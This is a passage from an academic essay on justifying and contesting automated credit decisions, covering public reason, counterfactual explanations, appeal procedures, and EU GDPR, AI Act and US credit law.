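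That formula leaves out the harm *h* to a good borrower whom the lender refuses. If the lender counted this harm, the threshold would be L/(L + g + h). With L = 4, g = 1 and h = 1, it falls to about 0.67, and the typical applicant gets the loan. LIME and SHAP can describe how the model arrived at 0.70, but that description doesn't settle whether *h* belongs in the formula.

Loi and colleagues make a similar point about a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. If the vendor trains the system to make as few mistakes as possible, letting in one terrorist counts as no worse than turning away one innocent fan. Security experts would probably object to this choice, but only if the vendor had disclosed it.

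### Whether a lender may use a postcode

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two areas apply for loans, and their files are identical except for their postcodes. In the first area 880 would repay, and in the second 760. A repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and a default costs it 4, so its threshold for lending is a repayment probability of 0.80.

| Policy | Approved | Repaid | Defaults | Profit | Good borrowers refused |
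|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore postcode | 2,000 | 1,640 | 360 | 200 | 0 |
| Use postcode | 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 400 | 760 |

Using the postcode doubles the lender's profit and excludes 760 people who would have repaid. Anyone can check the kind of evidence the lender uses, and Loi and colleagues accept that profit from free exchange can be a legitimate goal in a capitalist society. Borrowers in the first area could add that avoiding defaults keeps their interest rates down.

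Applicants in the second area can reasonably ask why their neighbours' defaults should count against them. Binns discusses a European court case about a similar question. Being a woman may be correlated with responsible driving without being its "real cause", and some people think only causes justify treating people differently. A postcode can also be a proxy for race. Loi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation would not reveal this, because race would not be among the model's inputs. A true explanation can also mislead in the opposite way. An applicant might be told that someone of another race would have got the loan, when the lender used race only to make the model's errors fairer.

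Under public reason, the lender therefore cannot justify using a postcode just by showing that it predicts repayment. The lender would also have to show what the postcode stands for and why it cannot measure that directly. With a mortgage this may be easy, because a house's location affects its value as security. With an unsecured personal loan, the postcode mostly gives information about other people, and the lender could ask about the applicant's own income and job instead. Using the postcode would then be hard to justify, especially where it correlates with race.

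### Whether a sound design justifies a mistaken refusal

Loi and colleagues offer a version of the Rawlsian defence of procedures described earlier. They argue that if an organisation consistently applies a justified design, even its mistaken decisions are justified. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the missing information does not exist, costs too much to obtain, or cannot be collected without invading people's privacy. People's future behaviour may also depend on free choices.

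An applicant might accept all this and still ask for an exception. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates a scarce life-saving treatment by lottery, until an employee recognises the head physician's son and gives him the treatment. That is unfair to the other patients. But if the hospital made an exception for every patient who wanted one, the lottery would no longer serve its purpose.

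This is a good answer to a borrower who really does have high debt and a late payment but would have repaid anyway, but not to an applicant whose file contains someone else's late payment. The lender could obtain the correct information cheaply and without invading the applicant's privacy. The applicant also isn't asking for an exception, since the lender could correct anyone's file and then apply the same rule.

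### Explanation as a condition of legitimate power

Design publicity explains systems so that people can judge whether they are justified. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that a justification is not enough, even a good one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computational systems give some people new or greater power over others.
2. Except in extreme cases, power is permissible only if people use it for good ends, in the right way, and with the right to do so.
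3. The last two conditions require that members of the political community be able to tell whether the powerful are meeting them.
4. They can tell only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions.
5. So the powerful have a duty to explain, which they owe mainly to the political community.

To support the third step, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. The next day a stranger claims to be a constable and orders someone to pick up some litter. The stranger may be telling the truth but can't prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority. The example is persuasive about the need to know who holds power, but it shows less about how much those people must reveal about their methods. A badge would solve the constables' problem without explaining how the computer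 chose them.

For methods, Lazar relies more on equality and collective self-determination. In his view, people lack equal standing if they cannot tell whether officials treat them as equals. He also compares a community that relies on mysterious models to someone who makes every decision by horoscope. Things may go well for both, but neither is fully self-governing.

Lazar thinks the powerful must be able to show a reasonably competent citizen which rules they applied, what data they used, whether they treated like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result, and who was responsible. He compares the question of what data they used to the rules of evidence in a trial. A person's browsing history, for instance, arguably should not affect their credit even if it is informative. He does not require an explanation of every decision, and much of what he does require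 is documentation and testing rather than an account of a model's inner workings, so he is closer to Babic and colleagues than his emphasis on explanation suggests. But he would object to a secret system even if it made only good decisions, just as he thinks people have reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator.

London's argument that accuracy matters more than explanation challenges this view. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. A lender and a refused applicant usually want different things.

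### Institutions and individual minds

If legitimate power requires explanations, opaque human decisions may seem illegitimate too. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the common reply that algorithms need only give the kind of simplified reasons people give each other.

In 2021, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure used the idea of public reason to answer the comparison between algorithms and human minds. Maclure argued that the comparison fails because it considers minds in isolation. A judge's brain may be as hard to read as a neural network, but the judge works in a court, where lawyers argue, judges give reasons, and a higher court can review them. Maclure would have the law require organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

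This is a good reply to people who use human opacity to excuse opaque models. But institutions can also examine models, and Maclure accepts that social and institutional solutions are often more trustworthy than technical ones. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses this point to argue against a strict explainability requirement. Trials, licensing and professional standards already give the public reasons to accept drugs such as paracetamol, and they could do the same for medical AI. But licensing a system doesn't give the people it affects reasons for the decisions in their own cases.

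Adams questions whether the decision-maker has to supply the reasons, since an explanation people find for themselves may be as good as one they are given. This is true in the loan case, as long as the applicant can get the records.

### What makes a government's explanation a good one

In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, the Oxford political theorist Pamuk (2025) sets three criteria for an explanation that would enable citizens to hold a government to account. It must be *intelligible* to the public; *normative*, meaning it defends the algorithmic system by some moral or political standard; and *systemic*, meaning it covers the whole system and its effects on society. Officials should therefore explain why they set the system up, what they designed it to optimise, how well it does so, and who gains and loses.

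She thinks the usual alternatives can increase the government's power. In March 2025, the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy that uses AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. In its first month and a half, 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked. If officials told a student which phrases had led them to revoke the visa, other students would learn what not to say, but nobody could tell from this whether the policy was defensible. To judge that, the public would need to know how officials defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used to train the system, and how they weighed wrongful revocations against missed cases.

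Publishing technical details may not help either. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to score the risk to children reported to its child protection service. The county was unusually open about its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the model is biased, and Pamuk says officials never publicly defended their goals and trade-offs to the families most affected.

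Pamuk's most successful case is the formula the British government used to assign A-level grades when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Officials explained they had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with past years. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the top civil servant at the education department resigned. She argues that the formula would have met Lazar's standards, since it was authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. People objected because it favoured private schools.

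The case shows that a system can follow proper procedures and still be unfair. It is weaker evidence that official explanations empower the public, because many students had a grievance before anyone explained the formula. They could already compare their grades with what they had expected.

Pamuk also objects that Binns's approach treats citizens as passive recipients of justifications that ideally rational people would accept. She would let governments appeal to controversial, even partisan, values and then face questions, protests and sanctions. Her approach is more realistic about politics, but it gives less protection to unpopular minorities. A government could satisfy most voters with its defence of using postcodes, even if their use left one ethnic group worse off. Public reason would at least require a justification that members of that group could reasonably accept.

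### Biased values and unsettled choices

Shared values can be biased. In a society where nearly everyone believed that husbands should control the family's money, a lender might find wide support for refusing loans to married women. Binns could reply that public reason depends on what reasonable people could accept as equals, not on what most people currently believe. But the same society decides who counts as reasonable, and it may dismiss the women's objections. Public reason therefore has to allow people to challenge the shared principles as well as their application. Loi and colleagues allow for this by treating every published justification as provisional and open to public criticism.

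Public reason may also be too vague to settle a design. Reasonable people can disagree about which definition of fairness to use, or whether an extra 200 units of profit is worth refusing 760 good borrowers. Binns leaves the shared principles to be worked out through debate among equal citizens. This gap is serious if public reason is supposed to select the right system, but much smaller if it only has to exclude bad ones. It can rule out justifications such as "our model says so" or a preference for one religion. A legislature, regulator or other authority has to make the remaining choices and give reasons for them.

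### Private lenders and individual claims

Lazar distinguishes three ways a community can authorise power. Public authorities act *in our name*. Some private companies govern *on our behalf*, as when online platforms enforce copyright law. Ordinary businesses act only *by our leave*, and standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to them. A lender seems to be an ordinary business, so Lazar's argument gives less support to the loan applicant than to someone the government has refused a benefit.

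Binns accepts that governments may face stricter standards, but notes that companies often have to justify themselves by publicly acceptable principles too. Lazar argues, about digital platforms, that consent counts only if people have a reasonable alternative. By the same reasoning, a lender can't justify a decision simply by saying that the applicant agreed to its terms. If most lenders relied on the same company's scores, an applicant would have little choice, and that company would have much the same power as a public authority. The case for applying public reason would then be strong, whoever owned the company.

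Karlan and Kugelberg deny that public reason supports a right to explanation in most cases. They are largely correct if this means a right to an explanation of each decision. Binns, Pamuk, and Loi and colleagues focus mainly on justifying systems, and a lender could defend its target, data, inputs and threshold without opening the applicant's file. But Lazar's account of legitimate power also includes due process, which lets people facing an adverse decision see the evidence and reasons for it and defend themselves. Where that standard applies, the lender would have to show the applicant the late payment.

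## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Showing the applicant the late payment does not reverse the refusal. The applicant still has to convince someone with the power to change the decision that the payment belongs to another person.

### Changing this decision or the next one

A person who accepts that a refusal was correct will want to know what to do before applying again. *Recourse* is the ability to get a better decision in future by changing one's own circumstances. A person who thinks the refusal was wrong will instead want to contest it, which means trying to get that decision changed.

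Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if the person it affects receives information that gives them grounds to demand that it be revoked, reviewed, corrected or rerun. The information doesn't have to be an explanation; a statement that the model was very uncertain about the case might be enough. It has to be strong enough to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to settle the outcome. The definition doesn't cover everything people ultimately need, since an applicant could have excellent evidence but no way to submit it.

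Recourse and contestation also give decision-makers different incentives to share information. A lender has little reason to hide advice that would turn an applicant into a good customer, but it may lose trust or face legal claims if the applicant discovers a mistake. The two also require different facts. Being told "If you had been white, you would have got an interview" doesn't help an applicant get the next interview, but it gives them a strong reason to demand a review.

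Good advice about how to get a better decision in future can still fail. Someone who changes jobs to earn more may be refused a loan again because the model also counts time with the same employer, or because the lender has replaced the model by the time they reapply. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that organisations could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period.

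In the loan case, the applicant could get the loan through recourse and still be worse off than they should be. If they pay down their debt and reapply with the false late payment still on file, they will score 0.55 and get the loan. With a correct file, they would have scored 0.70. Another lender that used the same model with a threshold of 0.60 would refuse them at 0.55.

### How software finds a counterfactual

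Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to help people understand, contest and change decisions without learning how a model works inside. Software searches for a changed file, x′, that would get the desired result while differing as little as possible from the real file, x:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed file and y′ is the desired output, so the squared term measures how far apart they are. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the file has changed. λ sets the weight of the squared term, and the software keeps raising it until the output is close enough to y′. Developers train many models with a similar search, but this one changes the data instead of the model.

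Somebody has to decide what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a starting point:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of entry k, which is the median of the gaps between each person's value and the median value. Dividing by it makes a £1,000 change in debt count for less if people's debts vary widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce explanations that change only a few entries, which are easier to understand.

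An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows that the choice of distance measure affects whether the suggested changes are realistic. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for the smallest changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. A cruder distance measure gave values for race such as −0.3, when only 0 and 1 had any meaning. After the researchers restricted race to those two values, the search gave one student an earlier grade average of −1.6. Rescaling the distance produced realistic grades.

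The explanations for Black students also included changing their race to White, which showed that the predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that even when an explanation leaves race unchanged, race may still have affected the prediction.

### The true statement a lender prefers

The same choice of distance can change the explanation the loan applicant gets. Suppose the model treats any debt over £20,000 as high, the applicant owes £22,000, and the median absolute deviation of debt is £8,000. Paying off £2,000 is then a distance of 2,000/8,000, or 0.25. The late payment is a yes-or-no entry, and most borrowers don't have one, so its median absolute deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Someone at the lender has to choose a distance for removing it, and nothing about the applicant determines the right value. The closest counterfactual is lower debt if they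 choose 1, but removing the late payment if they choose 0.1.

The lender could truthfully send any of these statements:

| Statement | Score after the change | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| "With lower debt you would have got the loan." | 0.55 | Pay down debt |
| "Without the late payment you would have got the loan." | 0.60 | Check whose payment it was |
| "With lower debt and no late payment you would have got the loan." | 0.70 | Pay down debt and perhaps check the payment |

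The statement about debt is true, short and easy to understand, but it hides the mistake. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for picking the explanation that best serves the decision-maker.

A lender could send the wrong statement even with good intentions. Designers of recourse software try to leave out things a person cannot change, and nobody can change whether they paid on time last March. A lender that wanted to give useful advice might therefore tell its software to ignore past events. But those events make up most of a credit history, and any records belonging to someone else would appear among them.

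Wachter and colleagues recognise that a single counterfactual may mention only correct entries, and recommend giving people several varied ones. They also make a good case that counterfactuals can help people find false data. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about a person, who would have to check them all if they didn't know which ones mattered. Three statements are enough for the loan applicant, but with a long file the lender would again have to choose which statements to send.

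### Which mistakes a counterfactual can reveal

Huang and Grote consider discrimination first. Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected after a personality test, could have used the statement "With a better test result you would have got an interview." But he would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder caused the poor result and that it did not affect his ability to do the job. By contrast, a statement that he would have got an interview if he had been of another race might have been enough on its own.

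A person may never receive the statement they need to contest a decision. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The software reports only the extra year because it counts that as the smaller change. Huang and Grote argue, rightly, that Kenji should still be able to rely on the statement about race, because how the software measures the size of a change has nothing to do with whether an employer may use race.

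Checking for discrimination can also take many statements. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are 7 combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023. Testing every combination would still miss proxies for race.

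A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The hospital tells him that he would not have received this rating if he ate meat. Vegan diets can lead to fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him the pattern behind the rating, but he needs medical knowledge to see that it doesn't fit him. He would need even more to make a convincing case, since thalassaemia can itself cause fatigue.

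Their last category includes clerical errors, outdated data and faulty formulas. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show that her debt-to-income ratio is too high. If the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, she could work out that hers was already below it. But mistakes can occur anywhere in a file, and the bank might not send the statement that would reveal this one. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should ask applicants to confirm their records, then rerun the model if anything is wrong. This is the right answer for the loan applicant too.

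### Evidence strong enough to overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would prove that a decision should change. In their notation, y is 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 otherwise, x is the applicant's true details, and x̃ is what the lender has on file. The true probability that someone with details x repays is p(x), the model's estimate is p̂, and the lender's threshold is τ. The lender approves anyone for whom p̂(x̃) > τ. They define three kinds of contestability:

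- A decision is *normatively contestable* if it does not match y, as when a lender refuses someone who would have repaid.
- It is *epistemically contestable* if it does not match the decision that p(x) and τ call for, which is approval when p(x) > τ and refusal otherwise.
- It is *somewhere contestable* if the lender's model would give an epistemically incorrect decision for some file close to this one.

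"Normative" here refers to the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not that aim is fair. Freiesleben and colleagues treat normative contestability as the strongest ground for overturning a decision, but it doesn't suit the loan case. If the model is right about the corrected file, the applicant has a 60% chance of repaying. If they would have defaulted, the refusal counts as normatively correct, even though the lender based it on someone else's record. The applicant has a good complaint whether or not they would have defaulted, because the lender's rule is to approve anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 50%. Epistemic contestability describes that complaint better.

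Their main negative result is that common explanation methods, even combined with sound common sense, show only that there is an error somewhere nearby. They trained a decision tree on the German Credit data and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not help. But perhaps the approval at 1,382 would have been the mistake, in which case the refusal was correct. (They had let this tree overfit its data. It was right 68% of the time, and approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.)

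This shows that such an oddity can't overturn a decision, though it might still meet Huang and Grote's lower standard for triggering a review. The result also concerns general rules of thumb, such as "similar people should get similar decisions", and not what people know about themselves. For example, anyone who had never paid late would see that something was wrong if told "Without the late payment you would have got the loan", even though the statement isn't odd in itself.

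Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify overturning a decision. The simplest is proof that an entry in the person's file is wrong, together with the model's new result after the entry is corrected. If the correction raises a loan applicant's score from 0.35 to 0.60, the lender must either approve the loan or doubt its own model.

Disagreement among equally good models can also count. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as random starting settings, so the same process can produce many models that perform equally well but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 of them, and 70 would refuse a particular applicant while 30 would approve. If approval is correct, 70 are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant:

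P(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The split shows that the result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to examine the file but not enough by itself to approve the loan. It does not mean that the actual refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is correct, the model that refused was right. Comparing the models also gives no protection against false data, since all 100 might refuse the applicant because of the same wrongly recorded late payment.

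The third kind is *overruling evidence*, meaning facts the model never considered. A student accused of cheating could produce early drafts of an essay. A borrower who did pay late could show that the bank's payment system had failed that day. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the models make the best possible use of it. But a lender won't have a tested model for letters about failed payments, so a loan officer would have to judge them. Applicants will also send only what helps their case. The proof therefore supports letting people submit new evidence more than it supports accepting what they submit.

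### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Behm could have asked whether he would have got an interview with a better test result, and whether he would have got one if he were of another race. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a similar right to change the inputs and see whether the outcome changes. People could use the results in an appeal without hiring a lawyer, and the organisation would not have to disclose how its model works. They could also choose what to investigate instead of relying on an explanation whose contents the organisation chose.

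Letting people query the system makes explanation hacking harder and draws on what they know about their own lives. But someone who has not seen their file would have little idea what to ask. If the file has 200 entries, testing the removal of each one takes 200 queries, and testing every pair takes another 19,900. An applicant who has seen the file and spotted a false late payment needs just one query to check whether it changed the result. People should therefore get access to their records before they start querying the system.

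The query also has to go to the model that made the decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that organisations would need to keep a copy of that model or calculate the counterfactuals when they make the decision.

Huang and Grote acknowledge drawbacks to letting people query a model. With enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information, so organisations would have to limit the number of queries. Each limit makes people less likely to find the evidence they need. Some people would also use what they learned to game the model, and already privileged people tend to be better placed to do so.

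People also differ in their ability to ask useful questions. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their habits better than anyone but can't tell which ones matter. Like Vredenburgh, they propose caseworkers, who could learn from earlier disputes which questions are worth asking. They leave open how much of this expense is tolerable.

A lender could avoid some of these problems by treating corrections separately from hypothetical questions. Rerunning a file after an applicant has shown that an entry is false reveals very little about the model, so the lender has no good reason to limit it. Limits make more sense for questions such as how much debt an applicant could have and still be approved. A regulator with wide access could test all 1,023 combinations for discrimination far more easily than an applicant with five queries.

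### What an appeal has to include

Evidence is useful only if someone has to consider it. Stewart, whose study of 168 legal cases comes up in "What the law requires and what has decided disputes", identifies five ways a challenge can fail:

- The person does not know why the decision went against them.
- They have an explanation but no evidence with which to test it.
- They have evidence but nowhere to take it.
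- There is an appeal, but reviewers follow no clear criteria.
- The challenge succeeds and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits a mistake but leaves it on the record.

A duty to explain addresses only the first of these.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions from companies, academics, public bodies and others about a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. Most submitters wanted the procedures that people already use to challenge human decisions, which begin with a review inside the organisation and can continue with an ombudsman, regulator, tribunal or court. Many called for enforceable rights and a remedy, such as a new decision or compensation, and several insisted on a human reviewer. National Australia Bank warned that human reviewers could introduce bias and reach results that others could not reproduce. Adobe worried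 that internal reviews would burden small businesses.

None of the submissions described in detail how a person would lodge a challenge. Most came from academics and the private sector, so they are better evidence of what institutions expect than of what refused applicants need.

Administrative law, which governs how public officials make decisions, offers more detail. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws lessons from the Australian system. The table applies some of that system's features to the loan.

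| Feature | What it would mean for the applicant |
|---|---|
| Notice of a likely adverse decision, with a chance to respond | The lender shows the applicant the late payment before refusing the loan |
| Statement of reasons, with findings of fact and the evidence for them | The lender says who reported the late payment and under whose name |
| Merits review | A reviewer checks whose payment it was and can approve the loan |
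| Judicial review | A court checks only whether the process was lawful and can order the lender to decide again |

A merits review avoids the weakness in Babic and colleagues' comparison with an appeal court, because the reviewer looks at the facts again. The chance to respond before a decision is made may be even more valuable, since the applicant could correct the file without having to appeal.

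A reviewer also needs the power to change the decision and has to act in time. Wachter and colleagues mention reasonable response times and contact with someone who has that power. If a seller will hold a house for three weeks and the lender's review takes six, the buyer can lose the house even if the lender reverses its decision.

With published standards, the applicant would know what to prove. For example, a lender could promise to ignore a disputed entry unless the credit bureau can show that it belongs to the applicant. The remedy would then have to include correcting the bureau's record, or the next lender would receive the same false entry. Because the bureau is a separate company, a regulator or court may have to order the correction.

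Even where an appeals procedure exists, people may be unable to use it. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision to remove content. Some of them got no instructions, no reply or no contact with a human. Another 245 chose not to appeal, some because they did not know how or expected no response. People refused a loan might try harder, because a loan usually matters more than a post, but they would face the same obstacles.

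### Who has to do the work

Contesting a decision takes time, confidence and often money, which people who have just lost a benefit or been turned down for a loan may not have. Several of the Australian submissions objected to leaving the whole burden on the people a decision had harmed.

The Australian scheme that wrongly averaged people's incomes shows how serious this objection is. Lyons and colleagues recount that people could take their debt notices to a tribunal, which overturned some of the debts. But the government's letters put the burden on recipients to prove that they owed nothing, many people never challenged them, and the government kept using the system. It did not concede that the scheme was unlawful until after a class action. Lyons and colleagues also cite the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, on governments that have used their appeals procedures as a reason to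 resist reform.

The earlier example of a lender that wrongly refused 200 people shows how this can happen. If 40 of them appeal and 30 win, 170 wrong refusals remain. The lender could still cite the 30 reversals as proof that its safeguards work.

Individual challenges can catch errors that audits are likely to miss. Audits are better at finding faults that affect many people, but an auditor who examines the model's overall results is unlikely to notice that one late payment belongs to somebody else. The applicant can see this immediately, which is reason enough to keep individual challenges. There may also be a reason to hear people that doesn't depend on catching mistakes. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, contrast theories in which contestation matters because it corrects errors with theories in which it matters as a way of respecting the people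 involved. They are writing about courts, and a private lender probably has a weaker duty of this kind to its applicants.

Lyons and colleagues call contestation the "last line of defence", and the objection rules out making it the only one. Organisations can take over much of the work by showing people their records before deciding and paying for independent audits. The law can allow advisers or groups to bring challenges on other people's behalf.

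A successful challenge should also help people who never complained. In the same example, 100 of the refused applicants had someone else's late payment on file, and 80 of those refusals were wrong. If one of the 80 proved that the bureau had mixed up two people's records, the lender could check every refusal that was based on a late payment from that bureau. The other 79 might then get their loans without appealing.

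## What the law requires and what has decided disputes

Laws on algorithmic decisions mostly require an explanation. Some add a right to contest the decision, but few require the decision-maker to justify it to the person affected. Older laws let people see and correct the records behind a decision, which in the loan case is more useful than many of the newer rights.

### What European data protection law says

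The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, deals with automated decisions in three places:

- Article 15(1) lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them. Its point (h) adds "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.
- Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that legislation authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented.
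- Article 22(3) covers organisations that rely on the contract or consent exception. They must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

None of these articles contains the word "explanation". Recital 71, in the preamble, says people should be able to obtain an explanation. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR does not give people a right to have a particular decision explained. They thought an organisation could comply with Article 15 by describing in general terms how its system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision.

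In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, came much closer to the second view. An Austrian woman, called CK in the judgment, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had found that she could not afford it. When she asked how the assessment had been made, the company claimed trade secrecy. It gave her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". A Vienna court saw clear signs that this information was untrue, since the operator had received the opposite assessment.

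The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information CK should receive. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The company was also to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

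The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and intelligibly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, but a system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit profile, the Court suggested, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

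The word "actually" means that a lender cannot comply by finding respectable reasons afterwards. The Court is therefore stricter than Babic and colleagues about whether an explanation is true, but less strict about whether the decision is justified. A lender that truthfully said it counted an applicant's postcode would have explained its decision, and Article 15 would not require it to show that postcodes ought to count. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may still forbid using postcodes.

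The Court also said that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision, which they could not fully do without understanding the reasons for it. Under European law, explanation is therefore now a way to help people contest decisions, much as it was in *AI4People*.

In the loan case, the lender would have to reveal that it used the late payment. A letter that mentioned only high debt would be true, but it would not tell the applicant which data the lender had relied on. The judgment helps an applicant less when their file has two hundred entries, because the lender could list them all and leave the applicant to guess which one mattered.

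The Court treated the accuracy of the data as a separate matter. People can check it under the opening words of Article 15(1), which entitle them to the data itself, and then have mistakes corrected under Article 16. The loan applicant would still need the explanation to know that the false entry had affected the decision.

### Trade secrets and human involvement

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a trade secret. The Court ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

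This is a sensible way to stop companies from using secrecy as a blanket excuse. It also lets the authority check whether an explanation is true, which the person who receives it usually cannot do. But the authority checks only after a dispute has begun, and disputes are slow. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK meaningful information, in a dispute over a contract for €10 a month. The Court of Justice did not explain what "meaningful information" meant until more than five years later.

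A larger gap is that a lender might avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Article 22 therefore still applies when a loan officer nearly always follows the bureau's score. It is less clear whether it applies when the lender built the model itself and its officers sometimes disagree with it.

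### The AI Act's right and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives people a right to explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

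Article 86 requires the organisation to explain its decision as well as its model. A lender would have to explain how its loan officer used the score, which is closer to the statement of reasons that public officials give. But the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence when a refusal is fully automated. AlgoSoc, a research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

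Article 86 also does not mention contesting a decision, and it provides no reviewer, deadline or remedy. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC campaigned for the right to explanation, and its reading fits the article's purpose.

It is hard to tell whether the right has taken effect, but on the AI Act's wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date under *Article 113*. Shortly before that date, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the general date stayed the same except for provisions with dates of their own. For systems in Annex III, the postponed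 provisions are Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, gives the same list. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not on that list.

Two other provisions make the right much weaker than that date suggests. Article 6, which determines when a system counts as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and so does not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, but it is uncertain which argument would succeed.

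The second obstacle is more serious. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system now in use, even after December 2027, until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, but a person refused a loan in late 2026 would be safer relying on the GDPR.

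The 2026 changes may do more for overseers than for individuals. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can go through the regulator that supervises a system to obtain the documentation the Act requires. The changes also allow more organisations to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lender could use such data to test whether postcodes were standing in for race, though the law does not generally require lenders to do so.

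### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before people worried about neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to state their specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a lender cannot merely report that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary, however, does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender can give a short reason such as "late payment" without justifying it.

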